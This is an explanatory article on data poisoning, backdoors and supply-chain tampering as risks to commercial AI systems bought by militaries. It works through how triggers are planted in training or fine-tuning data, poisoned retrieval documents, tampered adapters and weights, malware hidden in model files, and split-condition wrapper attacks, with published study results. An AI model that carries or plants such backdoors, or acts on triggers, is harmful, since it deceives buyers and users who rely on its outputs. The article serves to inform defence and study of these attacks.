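# Data poisoning and model exploitation as risks when militaries buy commercial AI

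## What a military buys from an AI vendor, and who else can reach it

Data poisoning and model exploitation are two ways of attacking an artificial intelligence (AI) system without breaking into the computer that runs it. Data poisoning means altering or adding training data so that the trained system behaves as the attacker wants. In model exploitation, an attacker finds inputs that make a finished system fail, or asks it enough questions to build a copy from its answers. Armed forces have particular reason to worry about both because they now buy much of their AI from companies that sell closely related products to the public, and they rarely see the training data or the full chain of suppliers behind what they buy.

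Most public evidence on these purchases comes from the United States. The US Department of Defense (which since 2025 has also called itself the Department of War) issues press releases about its AI vendors, and journalists have sued to obtain the contracts. The public record for other countries is less complete. Toh and Mullins (2026) mention in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the data analytics company Palantir licenses its targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, to US allies as well as to the US military. In a commentary for Federal News Network, Roslyn Layton lists DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent among the companies whose technology is reaching China's armed forces.

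The vendor is the company that sells the AI system to the military. It may or may not have trained the model inside, and whether it did strongly affects who else can reach the model.

### How a model learns, and what access to it means

Suppose a vendor sells a military a system that detects vehicles in drone images. It draws a box around each vehicle it finds and gives each box a label and a confidence score. This system is hypothetical, but companies have worked on similar ones. Project Maven is a US programme begun in 2017 to pick out targets with AI. Toh and Mullins name Microsoft, Amazon and the computer-vision specialist Clarifai among the companies that took up work on it after Google left.

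Nobody writes down for the detector what a truck looks like. Its developer collects thousands of images in which people have marked the vehicles, and starts from a model, which is a mathematical function containing a very large number of adjustable numbers. These numbers are the weights, and together they determine the model's behaviour. During training a program feeds the model an image, measures how far its answer lies from the marked one, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and goes on to the next image, millions of times over. Write x for an image, y for the marked answer, w for the weights, f(x; w) for the model's answer and L for the error. Training looks for the w that makes this total small:

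L(f(x₁; w), y₁) + L(f(x₂; w), y₂) + … + L(f(xₙ; w), yₙ)

Every example pulls on the same weights, and nothing in the sum separates an honest example from one that an attacker has planted.

A language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, learns from text in much the same way, with x as a passage and y as the word or word-fragment that comes next. The second notional system, an assistant that summarises reports, is built on a language model. A contractor takes a commercial model, gives it standing instructions and connects it to a store of patrol reports, intelligence messages and public news. Staff officers then ask it what happened in a district overnight. The US military already uses tools of this sort. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, the captain who leads the department's generative AI task force describes a "Spot Report Agent", built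 for World Cup security, that cut a reporting job from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. That figure comes from the builder and doesn't measure whether the reports were right.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset to suit it to a task. The detector's developer would probably download a general image model and fine-tune it on aerial photographs, so the finished detector would carry over whatever the original training run had put into the weights. Inference is running the finished model on new inputs, which leaves the weights unchanged. An officer's question therefore does not change the model that answers it, but a vendor that keeps the question can train a later version on it.

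Someone has black-box access to a model if they can query it and see its outputs, but not its weights. With white-box access, they can also read the weights and the internal calculations. An analyst or attacker who has the weights can calculate exactly how the detector's score would change if one pixel were slightly brighter, while one with only black-box access has to submit many variants of the image and compare the outputs.

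A buyer who can read a model's weights is still far from understanding them. An auditor can read source code line by line, but a weights file is a list of perhaps billions of unlabelled numbers. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) list other ways AI is harder for a buyer to deal with than ordinary software. Its behaviour varies so much with the input that testers cannot try everything, its performance may drift as its surroundings change, and weights from an upstream supplier can bring hidden flaws into a fielded system.

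### What the United States has bought since 2025

According to Lugo and Davis, the Department of Defense requested about $1.8 billion for AI for the 2025 fiscal year, and its portfolio for autonomy and AI was $13.4 billion for 2026. The 2026 figure includes drones and other autonomous machines, so the increase overstates the growth in AI alone.

The large language-model contracts began on 14 July 2025, when the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. CDAO (2025) gave each award a ceiling of $200 million, which limits what the department may spend but gives little indication of what it has paid. Documents released after a lawsuit show a closer relationship than a software licence would involve. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), all four agreements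 provide for the companies to give the department access to their best models and brief it on them, while the department may give the companies test datasets for military uses and briefings on missions and threats. The contracts include the phrase "iterative refinement of frontier AI models", where frontier models are the most capable of the day. An amendment of 27 February 2026 provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands. Anthropic agreed to build working prototypes on the department's own data, according to Built In's *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*. People and data therefore keep moving between vendor and buyer long after the contract is signed, and an adversary who gains access to the vendor may learn what the military tests for.

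The department launched GenAI.mil, its mass-market AI portal, in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini as the first model. OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and xAI's Grok joined it on 31 August 2026 (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three are approved at Impact Level 5, the department's cloud grade for sensitive but unclassified information. The department claimed 1.3 million users by May 2026 and 1.7 million by early July, a figure that came from its chief AI officer (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). By late September, more than 2 million people were using the portal in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham 2026).

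The counts of "agents", small assistants that users set up for a particular job, seem less reliable. The department cited hundreds of thousands in May and more than 100,000 in July. In September, an official complained to Vincent about being unable to build any (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

The department turned to classified networks next, announcing agreements on 1 May 2026 with SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic was not included, following a dispute over what limits a vendor may put on military use. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* covers "lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. According to Breaking Defense (2026), Level 6 means secret data and Level 7 is a semi-official label for more highly classified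 networks. The announcement shows which companies may deliver AI to these networks, but it is weaker evidence of what they have delivered. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still finalising details, and US Senator Warren (2026) complained in July that Congress had received almost no information about the terms and that Reflection had not yet released a model.

A memorandum of 27 October 2026 directs an advisory board to study the rules for getting onto classified networks, including how vendors reach customers' data there, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

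### Four forms of delivery

How much the buyer can check depends on who holds the model's weights. In the simplest arrangement, the vendor keeps them, or a cloud company that runs the model for the vendor does, and the customer sends inputs and receives answers through an interface called an API. A chat page gives users less access than an API. The official who spoke to Vincent said that GenAI.mil offered no API access, without which users cannot connect it to other software or test it automatically at scale. Both an API and a chat page give the customer only black-box access.

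The networks that carry US secret and top-secret material are air-gapped, meaning cut off from outside networks, as IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* explains. A model cannot run there from the vendor's public servers, so a copy of the weights has to sit inside. This does not necessarily let the buyer read them. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle supply the computing environments for such models, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*, and a vendor can encrypt the weights or forbid inspection by contract. The terms of the May agreements are undisclosed, so the public cannot tell whether the department has white-box access to any of the closed models it runs.

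The language model is one component of the Maven Smart System. Palantir owns the platform, although public money paid for its development, and Toh and Mullins note that its language models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. These models can be replaced without changing the user interface. Vincent reports that Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that all the Maven work had moved off Anthropic's models months earlier. Michael also said that users liked the newer ChatGPT better and found Grok much faster. If the models differ enough for users to notice, the buyer can learn little about a new model from a safety test of the old one.

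In the last form, a contractor adapts an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall into this category, and Reflection's would too. According to TechSpot, the attraction is that the buyer can inspect and modify the model. Layton argues that only inspectable models let a government test properly for bias and for compliance with its rules of engagement. She is right that testers need this access, but somewhat optimistic about how much inspection reveals. Developers can also release a model's weights without its training data, and adversaries can download the weights too.

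The table gives the usual position in each case. A contract can shift any of it.

| Form of delivery | The buyer | The vendor | An outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| API or chat page | Sees its own queries and the answers. Can change its instructions and the documents it attaches. | Sees the weights, and the queries if the terms allow. Can replace the model at any time. | Can query the public version. Can publish text or images that end up in training data or search results. |
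| Weights on a classified network | Sees the traffic on its network, and the weights only if terms and encryption allow. Can decide when an update goes in. | Sees the weights if it trained the model. Sees use only through cleared staff or shared logs. | Cannot query this copy. Can query a public relative, and may reach the training data or the file before delivery. |
| Part of a larger product | Sees the product's results, and may not know which model produced them. Can change settings. | Chooses and swaps the models, writes their instructions, connects the data. May have only black-box access to another company's model. | Can query the component model if its developer sells it publicly. Can plant material in sources that the product reads. |
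| Open-weight model adapted by a contractor | Can read and retrain the weights if the contract delivers them. Rarely sees the original training data. | Sees and changes the weights and the fine-tuning data. Rarely sees the original training data. | Has white-box access to the base model, though not to the adapted one. Can offer a tampered copy for download. |

The more closely a public model resembles the military's, the more an outsider gains from access to it, and vendors do make modified versions for militaries. Biddle (2026) obtained a contract document, reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, that asks OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the department say that this was a draft and that the signed contract has no such clause. A modified version may still share most of its training with the public one, and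 the case for military-only models starts from this overlap.

### Where an adversary can enter

Corrupting a model means changing its weights w, directly or through the training data, so that it behaves as the attacker wants. Making a model fail means finding an input x for which the output f(x; w) is wrong, without changing the weights. Copying a model means reproducing its weights or behaviour from pairs of x and f(x; w), without receiving the model file.

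An adversary can first interfere during data collection. The report assistant's language model learned from enormous quantities of public text, which anyone can publish. The detector's images may come from the web, data brokers or the military's own drones, and a subcontractor's staff often label the vehicles in them. One dishonest annotator could label a certain type of launcher as a lorry. The developer then picks a base model and training software, and an adversary can tamper with either where developers download them. Fine-tuning involves a smaller dataset and fewer people, which makes each person more worth bribing or hacking.

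The trained file then travels from developer to vendor to contractor to network, and someone could swap or alter it at each handover. The risk also depends on how contractors work. IBTimes UK, summarising an investigation by WIRED magazine, describes an allegation that an Accenture contractor connected a personal AI coding agent to an unclassified military system for about two months, and that the agent appears to have sent passwords and a network map to an outside website. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit. A former National Security Agency hacker quoted in the same account warned that malicious code could behave normally on an unclassified system and differently after a transfer to a classified one. There is no evidence that this happened, but a delivered model takes the same route.

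An adversary can often reach a running system without a login. The owner of the vehicles can change what the drone photographs by painting them, covering them or parking them oddly. The report assistant reads whatever its search function fetches, which may include an enemy's press release. GenAI.mil has a similar opening because its version of Gemini checks answers against cached Google search results. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some service members worry about what those results bring in. An adversary who wants a copy of the commercial model can query it from an ordinary account.

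Updates start the cycle again. The vendor may retrain the detector on images from recent missions, some of which show scenes the enemy arranged, or move the assistant to a newer language model with a different training history. Each update produces a new w that the buyer's earlier tests did not cover.

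## How poisoned training data changes a model

Planted examples change a model's weights in the same way legitimate ones do, and the buyer's chance of noticing them depends largely on what the attacker wants the finished model to do.

### General damage, chosen errors and backdoors

The crudest aim is a worse model. Flipping the labels on training examples lowers performance across the board, according to the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026). Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage in language models. They trained models in pairs that differed only in the share ε of corrupted text, then compared their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. The relative increase Δ roughly followed a power law:

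Δ ≈ C ε^a

Here C and a are constants fitted to the results. If the loss varied smoothly with ε, a would normally be 2, because the poison would change the weights in proportion to ε, and a small change in the weights near a minimum raises the loss in proportion to the square of that change. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues propose that rare examples account for much of what a model learns, which would give exponents below 2. Small doses would then do more harm than the smooth theory predicts.

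A developer has a fair chance of catching poisoning that damages a model's overall performance, because it lowers scores on ordinary tests. A buyer is less likely to catch it, because they have no version of the model trained without the poisoned data to compare it with.

A more careful attacker leaves the model's general quality unchanged and alters its answers only on chosen inputs. The attacker could make the vehicle detector label one type of launcher as a lorry in every image, or make the report assistant give a slanted account of one event. Testers will see the error if they happen to have enough pictures of that launcher or ask about that event.

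A backdoor makes the model err only when a trigger is present, such as a particular pattern painted on the launcher's roof. The detector labels the launcher a lorry when it has the pattern and labels it correctly otherwise.

### The backdoor objective

Write T(z) for an input z with the trigger added, and a* for the answer the attacker wants. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, define a backdoor attack by such pairs: a triggered input together with the attacker's answer. If the attacker plants m of them among n honest examples, training looks for the weights w that make this total small:

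[L(f(x₁; w), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ; w), yₙ)] + [L(f(T(z₁); w), a*) + … + L(f(T(zₘ); w), a*)]

The first bracket is the loss on clean data and the second is the loss on triggered inputs. The developer's own training program minimises both losses together because the planted pairs are in the same dataset as the clean ones, so the attacker never has to run this calculation.

The weights can satisfy both bracketed terms with little conflict. In the detector's case, x is an ordinary drone image, T(z) is an image of a launcher with the painted pattern on its roof, and a* is "lorry". Almost no ordinary image contains the pattern, so the model can output "lorry" when the pattern appears and the right label everywhere else. A model with millions of weights can easily store this extra rule.

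This is also why an ordinary accuracy test misses the backdoor. Such a test estimates how well the model does on inputs like those in the first bracket. Let p be the share of test images that contain the trigger, A the accuracy on clean images and B the accuracy on triggered ones. The tester then measures

(1 − p)A + pB

If no test images contain the trigger pattern, a poisoned detector's score is simply its accuracy on clean images. Suppose the detector gets 96% of clean images right and every triggered one wrong. Even if one test image in 1,000 contained the trigger, the score would fall only to about 95.9%, and a tester would probably attribute the drop to chance.

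Someone who rechecked the training labels would have a better chance of detecting the poisoning, because they would find launchers labelled as lorries. But the military buyer rarely has those labels.

### How an outsider reaches web-scale data

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could already edit the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an outsider could gain that ability, and found two weaknesses in how publishers distributed large datasets at the time.

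Publishers of image collections often released only web addresses and captions, because the pictures took up too much storage or raised privacy and copyright problems. Developers downloaded the pictures later, when some of the domain names had lapsed. Anyone who bought one of those domains controlled what its addresses returned, but not the captions. Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a widely used set of captioned images, for $60. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.02% of each of the ten datasets they examined, and 0.79% of the most exposed one.

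Wikipedia was vulnerable because its publisher's periodic snapshots captured each article at a predictable time. A false edit made just before that time would stay in the training copy even after volunteers had reversed it on the live page.

These findings are now partly out of date. The team notified Wikipedia, and six of the ten datasets adopted integrity checks, which compare each downloaded file with a digital fingerprint taken when the publisher listed it. A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has swapped the file since then, but not that the file was safe when it was listed. A harmless change, such as resizing a picture, also breaks the match.

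Later work looked at the ordinary web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied public comment sections, where an attacker needs neither a lapsed domain nor an editable encyclopaedia. They estimated the chance that planted text would reach a finished training set by multiplying three figures. Comment systems appeared on 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they sampled from a public web archive. When software reduced the pages to plain text, 71.9% of the comments remained. Of those pages, 5.5% then passed the filters that a developer uses to throw out junk:

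0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The same analysis ruled out planted advertisements because the archived copy of a page does not include their text. The 0.13% figure could be too high, since Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites and some sites with comment boxes may block automated posts. They also tested only one developer's filters, and the companies that sell to militaries do not generally publish theirs.

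### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must poison a certain percentage of the training data. If that were true, large models would be safer, because even 0.1% of an enormous corpus is more text than an outsider could plausibly plant. Most of the team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies risks from advanced AI) and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI.

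The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or word-fragments) of text per weight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. Each document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary writing, followed by a fixed trigger string and then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

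The researchers measured the attack's effect by giving each model 300 passages to continue, with and without the trigger, and comparing the perplexity of the results. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger indicates visibly broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, which makes 420,000 tokens in all. The smallest model normally trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The poisoned shares were therefore:

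- 600 million weights: 420,000 ÷ 12,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0035%, or about one token in 29,000
- 13 billion weights: 420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%, or about one token in 620,000

The largest model learned the trigger about as well as the smallest, even though poisoned examples made up a more than 20 times smaller share of its training data. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the smaller share.

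In another experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

Gibberish is a fairly mild harm. An enemy who got the trigger into a patrol report might stop the assistant from summarising it, but the officer would see at once that something was wrong. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it before the model had learned to follow instructions. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages in which a developer turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They also left open whether more complicated behaviour would need more poison. Both gaps matter to a military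 buyer because every assistant it buys has gone through post-training.

The figure of 250 poisoned documents is nonetheless widely cited. Graf and colleagues combine it with their own estimate and conclude that an attacker would have to post on between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the training data. The two figures are not closely comparable, because Souly and colleagues' documents were long and wholly under the attacker's control, whereas the planted comments averaged 37.5 words in the middle of somebody else's page. Graf and colleagues also found that when developers use a model to rewrite web text before training, as some do, the rewriting removes gibberish attacks but preserves about two-thirds of planted false claims.

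### Harmful behaviour that outlasts later training

There was already some evidence that the effects of poisoning could survive post-training. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, summarises an earlier experiment in which researchers poisoned 0.1% of the initial training data. Three of the four effects they tried lasted: producing gibberish, expressing slanted beliefs and leaking the user's prompt. The fourth, complying with dangerous requests, did not persist as strongly.

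Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), a team that again included Anthropic researchers, went further in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* by targeting an agent, a language model whose output a computer runs as commands. The hidden behaviour was a command to fetch a program from the attacker's server and run it, which could give the attacker control of the machine.

They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. Every later stage used clean data: examples of good answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, then practice tasks that a program marked automatically. They tried two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on that company's machines, so the attacker would not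 need to send the victim anything.

After all the training, the largest model produced the harmful command on about 51% of single tries when the prompt contained such a path, and at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of those prompts. If the chance had been 51% on every prompt, practically every prompt would have produced the command within 32 tries, so the chance must have been close to zero on a few of them. The rare string worked on only 10.5% of prompts in 32 tries. Without a trigger, the command almost never appeared. On five standard benchmarks run after the initial training, the poisoned models of that size averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%, a similarity consistent with the two-bracket formula.

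The attack's success depended heavily on how the planted documents were written. When they were sample conversations showing the harmful command, the file-path trigger worked on only 3.2% of prompts. The 92.7% came from documents that stated the rule in prose, written as change logs, forum answers and manuals. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model absorbs such statements as facts about the world, and that later training in how to behave does not correct them. Prose is also harder for a data filter to catch.

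The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the attack worked within 32 tries, after all stages of training. Figures in the rows for about 500,000 documents are averages of three runs on 100 billion tokens. The other figures come from single runs, in which the smaller models trained on less text. A dash means Hu and colleagues report no run.

| Trigger | Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion weights | 4 billion weights |
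|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 250 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| File path | 2,500 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| File path | about 500,000 | 13.1 | 51.9 | 92.7 |
| Rare string | 250 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| Rare string | 2,500 | 0.1 | – | 1.4 |
| Rare string | 50,000 | 0.6 | 20.8 | 0.8 |
| Rare string | about 500,000 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 10.5 |

All five runs with 250 documents failed. This does not contradict Souly and colleagues, whose documents were more than eight times as long (about 1,680 tokens against 200). The runs with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, are a fairer match for their 250, and even there the attack barely worked. In these experiments, putting a harmful backdoor in a finished assistant took closer to half a million documents, although 2,500 occasionally produced the command, so it would be wrong to quote 250 as the number needed.

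The results also vary widely between runs. With the file-path trigger, the three runs at 1.7 billion weights ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. An attacker who plants text on the web gets one run, at a time the developer chooses, and cannot test the attack on the real model first.

Researchers have not settled whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that the attack was stronger in larger models when the share of poison was fixed. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for a different kind of poison, comments favouring one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, planted in 0.1% of the training text. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, the comments raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 71.5%. After clean instruction training, the preference fell to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a clean model, and larger models lost more of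 the effect than small ones did. A general opinion may be easier to remove than a rule tied to a trigger, since ordinary training examples often touch on opinions but seldom contain the trigger. Neither team tested models as large as those that militaries buy.

### When the military's own data are the target

Souly and colleagues also tried poisoning at the fine-tuning stage. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They saw the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's API. A customer's poisoned file can therefore corrupt a closed model whose weights the customer never sees. Across the studies reviewed in *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a few tens of poisoned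 examples were often enough.

Sanderson and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught it to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of those refusals, or 90 examples, made the model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger phrase. One annotator could probably write 90 examples in a day or two.

When the developer followed training on the poisoned refusals with clean preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the backdoor almost disappeared. When the attacker had also corrupted a small part of the preference data, the backdoor returned. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and at most 1% of the preference pairs raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. With another common method of preference training, poisoning either stage alone failed, but poisoning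 both worked. A contractor who tests only one stage may therefore approve a dataset that becomes dangerous when combined with another.

Hu and colleagues used preference data from the same public collection, and their backdoor barely weakened, from 92.0% to 91.3%. The difference probably comes from which behaviour was hidden. Preference data about harmful requests directly discourage a model from answering them, but contain little or nothing about file paths and download commands. Later safety training protects a buyer somewhat against the behaviours it covers, and much less against others.

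For a military, the sensitive material at this stage is mostly its own: drone footage, marked-up images, old reports and the corrections that officers make to an assistant's drafts. Vendors may already receive some of it under the US contracts. Fewer people can access this material than can access the web, and Souly and colleagues note that there has been less research on how practical it is to infiltrate.

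An enemy can sometimes influence these data without infiltrating anything. If launchers regularly travel under the canopies of lorries, honest annotators will mark them as lorries, and a detector retrained on those images will repeat the mistake. A check of provenance would find genuine pictures from the military's own aircraft with labels from cleared staff. (Changing the weights or the model file directly is a separate attack, which the next section covers.)

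A false document can also mislead the report assistant through retrieval, which changes the input x but not w. The assistant searches its store and gives the language model the passages it finds along with the officer's question. For the attack to work, the search must select the false passage and the model must use it in its answer. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that researchers achieved both more than 90% of the time in an attack called PoisonedRAG, using five planted documents for each target question. Planting these documents takes far less effort than poisoning a training corpus, and the attack takes effect as soon as they are in the store.

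False documents that an assistant retrieves are also easier to remove than a backdoor in its weights. Once someone finds the documents, they can be deleted, whereas a developer who finds a backdoor may have to retrain the model. Deletion is not a complete fix if officers have already filed summaries based on the false documents, because the assistant may retrieve those summaries later, or a contractor may use them for fine-tuning.

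### The Pravda network

The best-documented attempt to influence language models from outside is probably the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) notes that the sites produce no original content. According to The Decoder, one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, so human readers are unlikely to be the intended audience. Pulse-Z, citing the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, reports that output grew from about 6,000 articles a day in 2024 to as many as 23,000.

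Researchers who studied the network named the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, they describe influencing chatbots as a "potential intent". The pattern of publication supports that reading, but they do not claim to have proved it.

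Estimates of the effect differ widely. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network and reported in March 2025 that 33% of the answers repeated them. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) describe a test they ran that April from Manchester and Bern, putting 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok several times each. Of the 416 answers, only 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four (8%) linked to a Pravda site, and four of those used the link to back the claim.

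Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full set of prompts, for choosing obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged the story as disinformation. These objections are serious, and the 33% looks too high as an estimate of what ordinary users see. But their own smaller study also has limits, which they acknowledge. It covers 13 prompts on one day. In that study, Gemini supported the false claim in 13.5% of its answers.

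All 34 links came from narrow questions about details that the mainstream press had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute the links to "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little reliable material, and think ordinary users are unlikely to run into the problem. This is less reassuring for a military, because an officer who asks what happened overnight in a remote district is asking about something with few good sources, and an adversary may have been the first to publish on it. Alyukov and colleagues concede that someone could create a data void on purpose.

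Neither audit shows that the network changed any model's weights. A chatbot connected to a search engine can cite a page published that same morning without being trained on it. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard describing the network as infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve. To distinguish the effects of training from those of search, a tester would have to repeat the questions with search switched off.

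As of October 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of an adversary poisoning a military AI system in service. This is weak evidence of safety, since a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears, and a military that found one would have good reason to keep it secret. The closest public evidence is still the chatbot audits. Three of the four products that Alyukov and colleagues tested (ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok) now have counterparts on GenAI.mil, though the versions there are newer and have different web access.

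## Tampering between the developer and the military user

An attacker with access to a finished model does not need to poison its training data. Unlike someone who plants text on the web, they can add a backdoor to the model directly, test its trigger and try again if it fails.

Someone could tamper with the vehicle detector at several points. A research laboratory trains a general image model and uploads it to a public repository such as Hugging Face, where developers share models. A contractor downloads the model, fine-tunes it on aerial photographs and passes it to the vendor. The vendor adds the software that loads the model and draws boxes around vehicles, delivers the package to a cloud host or a classified network, and later sends updates. Staff at each of these organisations can change what the user receives. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall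 and colleagues, 2026), AI development relies so heavily on public datasets and other people's models that no single organisation can fully vet them.

### What an attacker can change

The weights are the obvious target. An attacker could add the roof-pattern backdoor to the finished detector by briefly training it further on a mixture of ordinary and triggered images, all chosen by the attacker. The attacker could also edit particular weights directly.

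Running the model also requires a description of its architecture, meaning the layers of calculation and the connections between them. An attacker could add a small branch that detects the roof pattern and then raises the score for "lorry" above all the others. If the branch contains no adjustable weights, a contractor who fine-tunes the model on clean images will leave it intact. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) lists backdoors of this kind, along with poisoned data, among the risks that conventional data security does not adequately cover.

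Contractors often deliver fine-tuning as a small add-on file, called an adapter, instead of a complete new model. In the common low-rank method, the loading software takes a table of weights W from the base model and adds the product of two much smaller tables:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it holds about 16.8 million weights. An adapter made of a 4,096 by 8 matrix B and an 8 by 4,096 matrix A holds 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% as many. The detector now runs on the altered weights W′, but the base file is still exactly as its developer published it, so a check of that file alone would not detect any change.

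Some file formats can carry instructions that the computer runs when it opens the model. Malicious code in such a file attacks the machine, and the detector may keep labelling vehicles correctly. Developers can avoid this by using a weights-only format, which cannot hold runnable instructions. These formats rarely have significant drawbacks, according to NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the New Zealand edition of guidance first published by the Australian Signals Directorate (2025). However, a weights-only file can still contain backdoored weights.

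An attacker can also hide malware in a model's weights. Computers often store a weight as a 32-bit number, and changing the last 8 bits alters its value by at most about 0.003%. A detector with 50 million weights would have room for 50 megabytes of hidden data, with hardly any effect on its accuracy. Other code, such as the loading software, has to extract the malware before it can run.

### Known cases

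Most of the public cases involve malware rather than backdoored weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes a 2022 attack in which a software package that PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit, depends on was compromised. This let the attackers steal login keys from users' machines. In 2024, according to NCSC-NZ, people who installed a tampered AI library also unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining software.

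The same guidance cites 2025 research that found people were still uploading model files with malicious content to popular sharing sites, and that the sites' security checks were missing them. The agencies give no count and identify no victims. This is good evidence that attackers can use this route, but it gives little idea of how often they do or whether any defence contractor has downloaded such a file.

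The SolarWinds attack of 2020 may be a closer precedent for a military, although it did not involve AI. In AFCEA's *AI as an Insider Threat*, a security analyst working for the US Air Force recalls that a suspected Russian group got into the company's development system and planted malware in a software update that reached thousands of customers, including the US federal government. Checking the update's source would not have exposed the malware, because the update did come from SolarWinds. Tampered weights for the detector could likewise arrive in a genuine update from its developer.

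### Changing the answers without changing the model

In an August 2026 paper, Arif and colleagues describe a way to alter an AI system's output without changing the model. A commercial model runs inside a wrapper, the code that assembles the prompt and tidies up the answer. Configuration files hold the wrapper's settings. A suspicious condition placed entirely in the wrapper or the configuration files would be fairly easy to find, so they split it between the two, a method they call conjunctive poisoning.

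The wrapper W contains an inconspicuous marker. The configuration file contains two fingerprints, a and h, which are strings of characters calculated from other data. After the model has produced an answer, the wrapper checks two equations:

HMACₖ(marker) = a

SHA-256(N(W)) = h

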